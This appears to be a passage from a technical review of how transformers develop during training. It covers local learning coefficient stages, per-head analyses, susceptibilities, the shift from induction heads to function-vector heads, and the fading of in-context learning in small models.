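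Steepness does not affect the LLC. With a loss of 100*w*², each interval is ten times shorter than with *w*², but the intervals shrink at the same rate. For a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴, the contributions add up to 1, which is also the LLC of a model with two ordinary weights and one unused weight. The LLC therefore works like a count of the weights that matter, with an ordinary weight counting as one-half. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum and, in that sense, a simpler model.

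### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a model with millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC from random samples:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big[\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\Big],\qquad p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here ℓₙ is the average loss on *n* training sequences, and the expectation is over weights drawn from the distribution *p*. A larger β pulls the sampler more strongly toward weights with low loss, and a larger γ pulls it more strongly toward the original weights.

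The sampler starts at a checkpoint *w*\* and takes small steps, each combining a move down the gradient of the loss on one batch, a pull back toward *w*\* and random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the way, multiplied by *n*β. Along a direction where the loss is quadratic, such as *w*², and without the pull toward *w*\*, the loss rises by 1/(2*n*β) on average, so the formula gives the correct value of 1/2.

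For each checkpoint of their main language model, the group ran 20 such chains of 200 steps. This took about 200 GPU-hours across all checkpoints, compared with about 6 to train the model.

The estimate differs slightly from the quantity in the definition, which concerns vanishingly small increases in loss, because the increases measured in practice are large. The group set *n*β to 21.7, and their estimates for the language model are on the order of 100. An estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have a loss about 4.6 nats higher than the checkpoint.

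The pull toward *w*\* also makes steepness matter. With the settings for the language model, a direction in which the loss rises as *aw*² should contribute about

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{a+2.3}$$

The estimate is 0.15 when *a* is 1 and 0.49 when *a* is 100, although the true LLC is 0.5 in both cases. The estimates are therefore closer to a count of the steep directions around a checkpoint than to a count of all the weights that matter.

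### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The group's reason for expecting stages is Bayesian, like the theory of Lavie and colleagues. For the region around each minimum, one can calculate a free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe's formula gives its value for *n* samples as approximately

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

The first term penalizes a high loss and the second penalizes complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. The complex solution is then more probable when 0.01*n* is greater than 5 log *n*.

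| Samples | Advantage from lower loss (0.01*n*) | Penalty for complexity (5 log *n*) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Complex |

The switch is quick because the probability depends exponentially on the free energy. At 500 samples past the break-even number, the complex solution is over 80 times as probable as the simple one. If the loss gap were only 0.005, the switch would come at about 9,120 samples.

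A model that learned this way would stay near one solution, move quickly to a more complex one, and stay there for a while. Its LLC would level off before and after each move, so Hoogland and colleagues treat plateaus in the LLC as boundaries between stages. They offer the Bayesian picture only as an analogy, because a model trained by gradient descent need not move to a better solution as soon as that solution becomes more probable. The same caveat applies to the threshold that Lavie and colleagues calculated.

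### Five stages in a language model

The language model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each and about 3.4 million weights. The group trained it on text from the Pile for 50,000 updates, each using 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, at a constant learning rate. The vocabulary had only 5,000 tokens.

| Stage | Ends at update | Tokens by then | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
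|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 92 million | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | 670 million | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | 870 million | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing that the group could identify |

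To identify the first stage, the group compared the model's predictions with a table of how often one token follows another in the training text. The predictions came closest to the table around update 900, within 0.3 nats of the best possible match.

During LM2, the model began to use the position of each token. Setting its position embeddings to zero barely changed the loss before update 900 but raised it afterwards. The model also became much better at finishing common sequences, such as the three tokens that make up "Linux" in this vocabulary. The measure of this ability divides the loss at a given position in ordinary text by the loss on the last token of the common sequences, so a general improvement in the use of context would not raise the ratio.

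The induction circuit also began to form in LM2. The heads that later made up the circuit started writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream before induction was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. Two first-layer heads then attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose and the in-context learning score improved.

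Michaelov and colleagues did not check when induction heads form relative to the phases in which models learn word statistics. In this run, the heads formed after the model had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. The order also resembles the one that Edelman and colleagues found with Markov chains. However, their models counted tokens within each sequence, while this model learned the statistics of its training text.

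The timing fits less well with other work. For a batch of 100 and a context of 1,024, the law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that prefix matching starts to rise after about 1,400 updates. Here it rose after 8,500, about six times as many. The smallest model in their fit had MLPs and about 15 times as many weights as the one here. Chen, Luo and Pan also saw the strongest induction head form later in the smallest Pythia model than in a larger one, so very small models may be slow to form induction heads. The small vocabulary is probably not the cause, because copying was easier to learn with fewer labels in the clamping experiments.

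LM4 starts 0.9 billion tokens into training and ends at 1.7 billion. That is mostly within the 1 to 3 billion range that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models, even though those models processed about ten times as many tokens per update.

The group also trained a one-layer model, which can't form the usual induction circuit. Like the two-layer model, it matched the table of token pairs most closely at update 900, and it also began to use positions and learn common sequences then. But update 900 was the second plateau in its LLC curve, because the estimate fell between updates 400 and 900. The same change in behaviour can therefore mark the end of the first LLC stage in one model and the second in another.

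### Five stages in a regression model

The second model learned to do linear regression from examples. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, a list of four random numbers. Each example has four random inputs and an output, which is found by multiplying each input by the corresponding number in the rule, adding the results, and adding some noise. With the rule (2, 0, −1, 1) and the inputs (1, 3, 1, 0), the output is 1 before noise. The model reads up to eight examples and predicts the output of each from the ones before it.

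Inputs never recur exactly, so an induction head would have nothing to match. The model has about 52,000 weights in two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, and was trained for 500,000 updates.

| Stage | Ends at update | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict without the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
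| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It got worse on them still, and many weights shrank to almost zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing that the group could identify |

The rules average to zero, so the best prediction without examples is zero. The model's predictions shrank towards zero during LR1 and were smallest just after it. In its first stage, the language model similarly learned the best prediction that uses only the current token.

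When the model first learned to use the early examples in LR2, its predictions late in the sequence temporarily got worse. Its gain from the fourth to the eighth example had levelled off by about update 23,000, while its gain from the first four kept growing until the end of training.

The loss changed little after LR2, but the LLC fell by 56. The model still improved slightly on typical inputs, but it got worse at using the examples when inputs were drawn with more than three times the usual variance. Over the same period, a large share of the weights that rescale the residual stream before the output went to zero, although training used no weight decay.

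When a model multiplies a value by zero, the weights that later act on that value no longer matter. If each of those weights had contributed one-half to the LLC, about 113 would have had to drop out to lower it by 56. Hoogland and colleagues think this collapse explains part of the fall, but they do not claim to have shown this, because the weights came close to zero without reaching it and other causes may have contributed.

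### The same stages with other seeds

The group repeated both experiments with five seeds, which changed the initial weights and the batches together. The LLC curve of every language model showed LM1 to LM4. In three of the five, LM5 split into two further stages. All five regression models showed LR1 to LR5, and their curves differed very little.

If 45 percent of seeds departed from this order, all five runs would still follow it about 5 percent of the time. Five out of five is therefore good evidence that the order is typical, but it does not rule out a sizeable minority of exceptions.

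The result is less informative about timing, because the group published the curves for all the seeds but the exact updates at which stages end only for the main run. It is therefore unclear whether LM4 starts within a few hundred updates of 8,500 in every run or varies by thousands. The seed comparison also concerns the shape of the LLC curve, whereas the group's account of what the model learns in each stage comes from the main run. The other seeds support that account only to the extent that the same shape has the same cause.

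The split in LM5 may not mean much, and the group draws no conclusions from it. The estimates are noisiest late in training, the group ran fewer sampling chains for the additional language models, and even the main run's LM5 could be divided further.

### Where the boundaries come from

To find plateaus, the group smooths the LLC curve and calculates its slope against the logarithm of the number of updates. A boundary is easy to place where the curve switches between rising and falling, because the slope passes through zero. Where the curve only slows before rising again, the slope may never reach zero, so the group accepts the flattest point as a boundary if its slope is below a chosen tolerance.

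The two tables show that the language model's LLC rises in both LM1 and LM2 and again in both LM4 and LM5, so the boundary within each pair depends on the tolerance. The boundaries on either side of LM3 are turning points, where the LLC switches between rising and falling. The regression model also has two boundaries of each kind, with turning points at the ends of LR2 and LR4. So a stricter tolerance could merge several stages, but the boundary at the end of LM3, where prefix matching begins to rise, would remain.

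The evidence for LM3 is a fall in the LLC of only 1.57, compared with a rise of 58 over the whole run. A dip that small could be noise in a single curve, but it appeared with all five seeds. The evidence for LR5 is weaker. The LLC rose by 3.56 during that stage, less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 that the group found when they repeated the regression estimates with different random numbers. They reduced this noise within each curve by using the same random numbers at every checkpoint.

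The choice of data can also create or hide a plateau. The group thinks the small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because each token pair is rarer when the vocabulary is larger. Pythia and GPT-2 have vocabularies about ten times as large, so the boundary might be much less visible in them.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a model mid-training is usually not at one. The sampler can then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. A strong enough pull toward the checkpoint prevents this, and it gave stable estimates throughout training, but nobody has a theory of what the estimate measures away from a local minimum. The group speculates that it might be the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights.

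The falls in the LLC do not fit the theory well either. In the trade-off above, a model moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC. Lowering the LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would not have moved to the more complex solution first.

All of this evidence is correlational. The stages coincide with changes in the model's heads and predictions, but the group did not alter a model's degeneracy to see whether its structure would change. They describe their two models as case studies and do not claim that transformers with other architectures, data or training settings go through the same stages.

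### Comparison with curvature

Researchers more often describe the shape of the loss with the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures curvature. Minima with different LLCs can have the same Hessian. For example, the Hessians of *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ and *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ are both entirely zero at the origin, but the LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, and its largest eigenvalues, which measure curvature in the steepest directions. These statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries. The curvature fell from about update 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and rose from about update 120,000 while the LLC was falling.

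The LLC adds less information to the loss curve than to the Hessian. The ends of LR1 and LR2 are clearly visible in the regression model's loss, so the LLC was needed only to locate the two later boundaries. The group published no comparison with the Hessian for the language model. Olsson and colleagues could have dated the formation of induction heads in the 2022 models from the bump in the loss alone, but an earlier boundary such as the end of LM2 is harder to see in a loss curve.

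### One head at a time

The LLC of a whole model can show that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, by some of the same researchers, estimates the LLC of single heads in the same kind of two-layer model. For each head, the researchers let the sampler change only that head's weights.

The 16 heads start with similar curves that later diverge. The researchers clustered the curves by shape, without using any information about what the heads do, and the clusters matched the types they had identified separately from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorize common sequences of tokens. Second-layer heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower values than those that had memorized more sequences.

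Some heads changed roles during training. The heads that ended as previous-token and induction heads in this small model were still helping to predict simple memorized sequences at update 8,500, the end of LM3. Xu found that some induction heads in larger models later became attention sinks or duplicate-token heads.

The researchers also measured the loss on different kinds of text. The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and tested this by removing each head in turn. Removing that head harmed predictions of repeated punctuation and special characters the most, while removing the other did not show this bias.

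The two heads also began to contribute to in-context learning at different times, so what looks like one phase change in the model's overall score can be two heads forming one after the other. This makes it harder to compare timing between seeds, because the overall score does not show which head formed when.

The researchers caution that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. They trust the estimates more for ranking heads than for their exact values.

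### Susceptibilities

Measuring a head on code instead of ordinary text replaces the data entirely. Later work in the same line of research uses susceptibilities, which measure how a property of the model, such as the state of one attention head, responds to a very small shift in the mixture of training data. The shift might put slightly more weight on tokens that complete a repeated pattern.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates susceptibilities for individual tokens throughout training and maps them with UMAP, which places points with similar measurements close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings or repeated patterns, form regions of the map that grow and separate as the model learns. The paper compares these regions to the parts of a developing embryo.

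The maps for three further seeds look much like the first. The same kinds of pattern appear at the same ends of the map, and each map has a separate "fin" of tokens that represent spaces. The curves of average susceptibility for each kind of pattern also have similar shapes in all the seeds, and those for induction patterns in the second layer's heads are especially regular. The seeds differ most after the curves for different patterns begin to spread apart.

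This fits the whole-model LLC results, in which the seeds agreed on the early stages and differed in LM5. However, the agreement between the maps is a visual judgement, and UMAP does not preserve distances faithfully, so similar maps are weaker evidence than similar curves. Seeds with similar maps may also use different heads within a layer, because the map combines the responses of all the heads.

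### Speeding up and preventing the circuit

*Patterning* (2026) turns the measurement around. If susceptibilities predict how the model responds to a change in the data, then one can calculate which change in the data would produce a desired response:

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

Here *d*μ is the desired change in the measured properties, χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ† is its pseudoinverse (the closest thing to an inverse for a table that may not have one), and *dh* is the change to make to the data weights.

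As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent more weight on repetitive text raises a measure of the induction circuit by 0.4 and a measure of memorized sequences by 0.1. Suppose also that 1 percent more weight on other text leaves the induction measure unchanged and raises the memorization measure by 0.2. Raising the induction measure by 0.4 without changing the memorization measure would then take 1 percent more weight on repetitive text and 0.5 percent less on other text.

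In the paper's experiment on a small language model, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the table of susceptibilities. The second component linked repeated patterns in the data to the induction circuit in the model's weights. They then reweighted the training data along this component from the start of training. Giving induction patterns more weight made the induction heads form earlier and become stronger. Giving them less weight delayed the circuit, and suppressing them kept it from forming.

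This is stronger evidence than stages and circuits appearing together, because the researchers changed the data and the circuit changed with it. Since the intervention was on the data, the experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the text an induction circuit needs, but not whether the degeneracy of the loss drives the circuit's formation or only accompanies it.

The result also agrees with the experiments of Chen, Luo and Pan, who chose their passages using a different method, but not with Aoyama and colleagues' conclusion that repetition leaves the emergence point unchanged.

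## In-context learning after induction heads have formed

Induction heads form early in training, but the way a model uses its context keeps changing long afterwards. In language models, other heads come to account for most of the model's ability to learn a task from examples. In small models trained on artificial tasks, this ability can fade while the loss keeps falling. The evidence on language models comes from one run of each model, and the studies of fading usually used only a few seeds.

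### Finding function-vector heads

To continue the prompt "France: Paris, Spain: Madrid, Japan:", a model must infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals. Function-vector heads carry compact representations of tasks like this one.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by replacing their outputs. For each head and each task, they averaged the head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that a prompt might pair France with Madrid, and ran the model on the shuffled prompt with that one head's output set to the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

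$$S_{\text{FV}}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *ā* is the average output of head *a*, and *f*(·)[*y*] is the probability the model gives to the correct answer *y*. If the replacement raises the probability of "Tokyo" after the shuffled prompt from 0.10 to 0.16, the score is 0.06. This score measures an effect on the model's answer, unlike the prefix-matching score.

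They scored every head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and took the top 2 percent on each score as function-vector heads and induction heads. The function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The lack of overlap means less than it seems to, because in four of the models the top 2 percent is only one to three heads. The two scores are also related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score.

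Induction scores were similar across the 12 models, but function-vector scores varied, with no clear trend by size. They were very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 and unusually high in Pythia 1B and 1.4B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models with wide heads relative to their size develop stronger function-vector heads. Each model comes from only one training run, so an unusual seed could also explain some of the differences.

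### What removing the heads does

Yin and Steinhardt compared how much induction heads and function-vector heads contribute by replacing the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads with their average outputs. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads, with ten examples in each prompt. Replacing the outputs of function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew with model size.

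Most of the damage from removing induction heads came from removing those that also score highly as function-vector heads. When the researchers spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. Heads that only perform induction therefore seem to matter little for these tasks. The test can't rule out that heads with both roles use induction, because it left them in place.

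In models with more than 345 million weights, by contrast, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though this gap was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the score and few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task shown by a few examples) measure different things. This fits the finding by Şahin and colleagues that the score mostly reflects copying.

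In models with fewer than 160 million weights, removing either kind of head changed the score no more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads had a large effect in small models. However, they removed one head at a time while keeping the attention patterns fixed, and their clearest results came from models without MLPs.

Pythia 70M also differed from the larger models on the few-shot tasks, in that removing induction heads hurt it about as much as removing function-vector heads. A second seed might change the result for any one model, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a trend across 12 models. So the relative importance of the two kinds of head seems to depend on model size, even though both appear at nearly every size.

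### From induction head to function-vector head

In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, function-vector heads appeared long after induction heads, at about 34 billion tokens, or 11 percent of the way through training. This timing is approximate because they used only eight checkpoints per model. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores rose slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training.

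Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores at first matched those of heads that stayed induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. This is less surprising given that induction heads formed first, so a head had little opportunity to become a function-vector head before then.

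They offer two explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. This explains why the change goes only one way, but not why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. The second is that the changing heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention is divided among more functions. But if this combination were what made the heads important, function-vector heads without an induction role should contribute little, and removing them substantially hurt performance.

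Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the first explanation by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues came close to doing this with HAPAX. Their model had few induction heads, and those were weak, but it still developed function-vector heads. Strong induction heads may help function-vector heads form, but they don't seem necessary. Not all former induction heads become function-vector heads, since those that Xu followed in Pythia 1B became attention sinks.

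In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues found that function-vector heads also emerge after induction heads in grown and looped models, which had a different design and different training text from the earlier models. Their grown model starts with four layers and reaches its full depth by copying layers. Its 12 strongest function-vector heads descend from eight heads in the original four layers, and six of the 12 descend from just two of those eight. The induction heads descend from four original heads. Each design had only one seed, so these counts may differ in other seeds.

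The grown model also finished with lower function-vector scores than the standard model but better few-shot performance. The score ranks heads within a model by their effect, and comparing scores between models seems to be a poor way to tell which one learns better from examples.

### Several circuits in one small task

Function-vector scores rise gradually, but the underlying circuits may not form that way. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained two-layer attention models, each followed by an MLP, on a small counterpart of the capital-city problem. Each of its three tasks labels the same 64 classes of item differently. A sequence shows four labelled items from one task and then a new item, so the model has to infer which task applies.

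With one head per layer, the model went through three circuits.

| Accuracy at the plateau | First layer | Second layer | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 percent | Attends to the new item | Attends to the new item | No context |
| About 75 percent | Attends to the labels | Attends to the new item | Labels only |
| 100 percent | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the joined pairs | Items and labels |

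The first circuit retrieves the labels that the new item has across the tasks and outputs one of them as a guess, which is correct about a third of the time. The last circuit resembles an induction circuit because its first layer functions as a previous-token head.

The middle circuit works by elimination. Suppose there are two tasks, every class has its own label within a task, and the new item is labelled A in one task and B in the other. If B appears among the examples, it belongs to a different class in the current task, so the answer must be A. With eight classes and four examples, B appears in the context four times out of seven. Guessing in the remaining cases brings accuracy to 4/7 + 3/14, or about 79 percent.

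When the group reduced the problem to a single task and always put the answer in the context, the ordinary induction head formed instead. The number of stages after the start of training therefore depends on the task, as it did in the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues.

The published curves for the three circuits include several seeds. With more heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads could develop different circuits at the same time, but the attention measures still changed abruptly. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits in large language models could also change abruptly in ways that don't show in the loss.

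### In-context learning that fades

In all these cases, the model ends up better at using examples. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a model can also end up worse at it. They used the image task of Chan and colleagues (2022), in which the model sees eight labelled images of handwritten characters and has to label a ninth. Three of the eight belong to the same class as the ninth, and every class keeps its label throughout training, so the model can label the ninth either by using the context or by memorizing each class's label.

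Two tests separate these strategies. One labels the classes 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so the model has to find the answer in the context. The other leaves the ninth image's class out of the context, so the model must rely on memory.

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 updates, and in-context learning had looked permanent. The 2023 group trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million updates. Accuracy on the context test peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline in in-context learning.

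The group ran two seeds of every experiment and saw no qualitative difference between them. Kapl and colleagues later reproduced the fading with four seeds for each of their model designs. Seeds gave different results when the 2023 group replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. With one initialization seed, in-context learning never appeared on these data. In the runs where it did appear, it later faded on all eight of the group's LLaMA-based datasets.

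The group also changed the model and the data to see what affects the fading.

| Change | Rise of in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as fast |
| Wider embeddings | Higher peak | Slower |
| More classes | Higher peak | Slower |
| More images per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak | Faster |
| Some classes much more common than others | Peak much later | Slower |
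| A few classes making up most of the data | Never appears | None to see |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | Appears | None within the run |

Adding classes helped in-context learning more than adding images per class. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly for 12,800 classes of 20 images than for 1,600 classes of 160. This may be because each class appears less often, which slows memorization.

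Width seems to matter because memorization and in-context learning compete for space in the residual stream. Wider models did consistently better when the task could be solved only by memorizing, but not when it could be solved only from the context. So the extra width probably lets the two strategies coexist rather than improving in-context learning itself.

The penalty that stopped the fading is L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It worked on the MLPs or the image encoder, but not on the attention layers alone. This supports the competition account, since earlier work had located memorized associations in the MLPs. The fading returned when the penalty was too strong.

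These experiments seem to conflict with those of Musat and colleagues, in which the model memorizes a table of token pairs first, which delays the induction circuit. The order probably depends on how long memorization takes. A model can learn a table of token pairs quickly, but it takes much longer to memorize thousands of classes with varied images, so in-context learning has time to appear first.

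### Two strategies that share heads

The 2023 study described the change as one from using the context to using memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only models with 12,800 classes and two labelled images before the query, and found that the final strategy still uses the context.

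The most useful test swaps two labels. For example, character X might always have label 24 during training and Y always 25. The test context then pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the model has to label X. It answers 25 if it reads the pairing from the context and 24 if it relies on memory. Early in training the models answered from the context, and by the end they answered from memory. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

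However, the fully trained model did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the context. It had learned to search the context for the label it associates with the query and copy it, so that label had to be there. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

The second-layer heads that do this copying were previously induction heads. Combining the final second layer with the first layer from any earlier checkpoint of the same run reproduced the model's behaviour at that checkpoint, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer stopped the behaviour from changing. In an ordinary run, the change therefore comes from the first layer, whose heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. A head can stop behaving like an induction head with almost no change to its own weights, which is one way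 induction heads in larger models might disappear.

Because the two strategies share heads, they also help each other. Models learned slowly when only in-context learning could solve the task, but quickly when given the finished second layer from a model that had gone on to memorize. Second layers from a model for which in-context learning was never useful also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training. Later ones had presumably become too specialized.

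The order of training also matters. Models that had fully learned the memory-based strategy never developed in-context learning when they were then trained on the ordinary data.

The group reduced all this to a toy model with four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

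The starred lists are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the others. In-context learning needs *a*, *b* and *c*, and the memory strategy needs *d*, *b* and *c*, so *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer. The errors of the two strategies are multiplied together, so reducing either one lowers the loss. The last term is zero only if *a* or *d* is zero, so the model can't keep both strategies. The constant μ stops in-context learning from bringing the loss to zero.

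In the simulation, the memory strategy was slower to learn because *d* had 160 numbers and *a* had only 20. The model learned *a* first, then lost it as it learned *d*. With μ set to zero, in-context learning became dominant and remained so.

This predicts that matching the context, the faster strategy, should last in real transformers if it is as accurate as memory. To test this, the researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the query, whereas in the ordinary task it is a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. The result for the larger model is weaker, because in-context learning had not fully faded by the end of the run even in the ordinary task. The main text doesn't give the number of seeds for the transformers.

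### General and specialized solutions in regression

Fading also occurs in a task with no labels to copy. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict outputs from examples that follow a hidden rule, a list of eight numbers. They drew the rules from a fixed set of *M*, which the model could in principle memorize, whereas Hoogland and colleagues had trained their regression model with a new rule for every sequence.

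This leaves two good ways to estimate the rule from the examples so far:

$$\hat t_{\text{general}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

$$\hat t_{\text{special}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-t_m^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

*X* and *Y* hold the inputs and outputs seen so far, σ² is the noise variance, and *t*₁ to *t*_M are the rules in the set. The general solution, ridge regression, works for any rule. The specialized solution averages the known rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples.

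For instance, suppose each rule is a single number, the set contains only 1 and −0.5, and the noise variance is 0.125. After one example with input 1 and output 0.8, the general solution estimates the rule as 0.8/1.125, or 0.71. The specialized solution estimates it as almost exactly 1, because −0.5 could hardly have produced 0.8. The specialized solution is more accurate when the rule is in the set but useless when it is not.

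The researchers trained models with *M* from 1 to 32,768, and one with unlimited rules. At intermediate values, the models first approached the general solution and then moved to the specialized one, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Panwar and colleagues had briefly described this pattern in 2024. To compare the runs, Carroll and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the predictions of all the models together. The models' training paths bent further toward the general solution as *M* grew, up to a threshold beyond which the finished models stayed close to it. The main analysis follows one path for each value of *M*, so it shows that the paths depend smoothly on the data but gives little evidence about how they vary across seeds.

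Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity that Hoogland and colleagues had proposed, in which the general solution is simpler and the specialized solution is more accurate. With more rules, the specialized solution has to store more and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, so the change should come later or not at all. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of their transformers as a measure of complexity and report that it supports this account, though the evidence is again correlational.

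*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park and colleagues, 2024) is about transformers trained on Markov chains. Carroll and colleagues list it as an example of one solution replacing another, and the 2025 study of shared heads cites it on competition between strategies.

### Whether language models lose the ability

All clear cases of fading come from small models on artificial tasks. In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented it in large language models. Researchers who have followed language models since then have mostly found the opposite. Few-shot accuracy rose throughout training in all seven Pythia models. It also rose in the standard, grown and looped models that Kapl and colleagues trained, even though those models' in-context learning scores weakened.

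Language models might keep in-context learning for several reasons. Text contains many rare words, and moderately uneven frequencies delayed the fading in the image task. A repeated token is also identical each time it appears, like the matching images that made in-context learning persist. Regularization may help too. Kapl and colleagues trained their language models with weight decay, which has a similar effect to an L2 penalty, but trained their image models, which showed fading, without it. The two sets of models also differed in almost every other way.

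Rising few-shot accuracy is weak evidence against fading, though, because a model can answer many of the test questions partly from memory. A model that has learned more capitals will do better on the capital-city task even if it is no better at learning from the examples. The image studies avoided this problem by giving familiar classes new labels that the model could not have memorized.

Random tokens come closer to such a test in language models. In Xu's runs of Pythia 1B and OLMoE, the ability weakened on random tokens after induction heads formed. This result comes from one run of each model on one narrow task, so it could be specific to those runs, or could reflect a preference for likely words over random ones, rather than the kind of competition seen in the image models.
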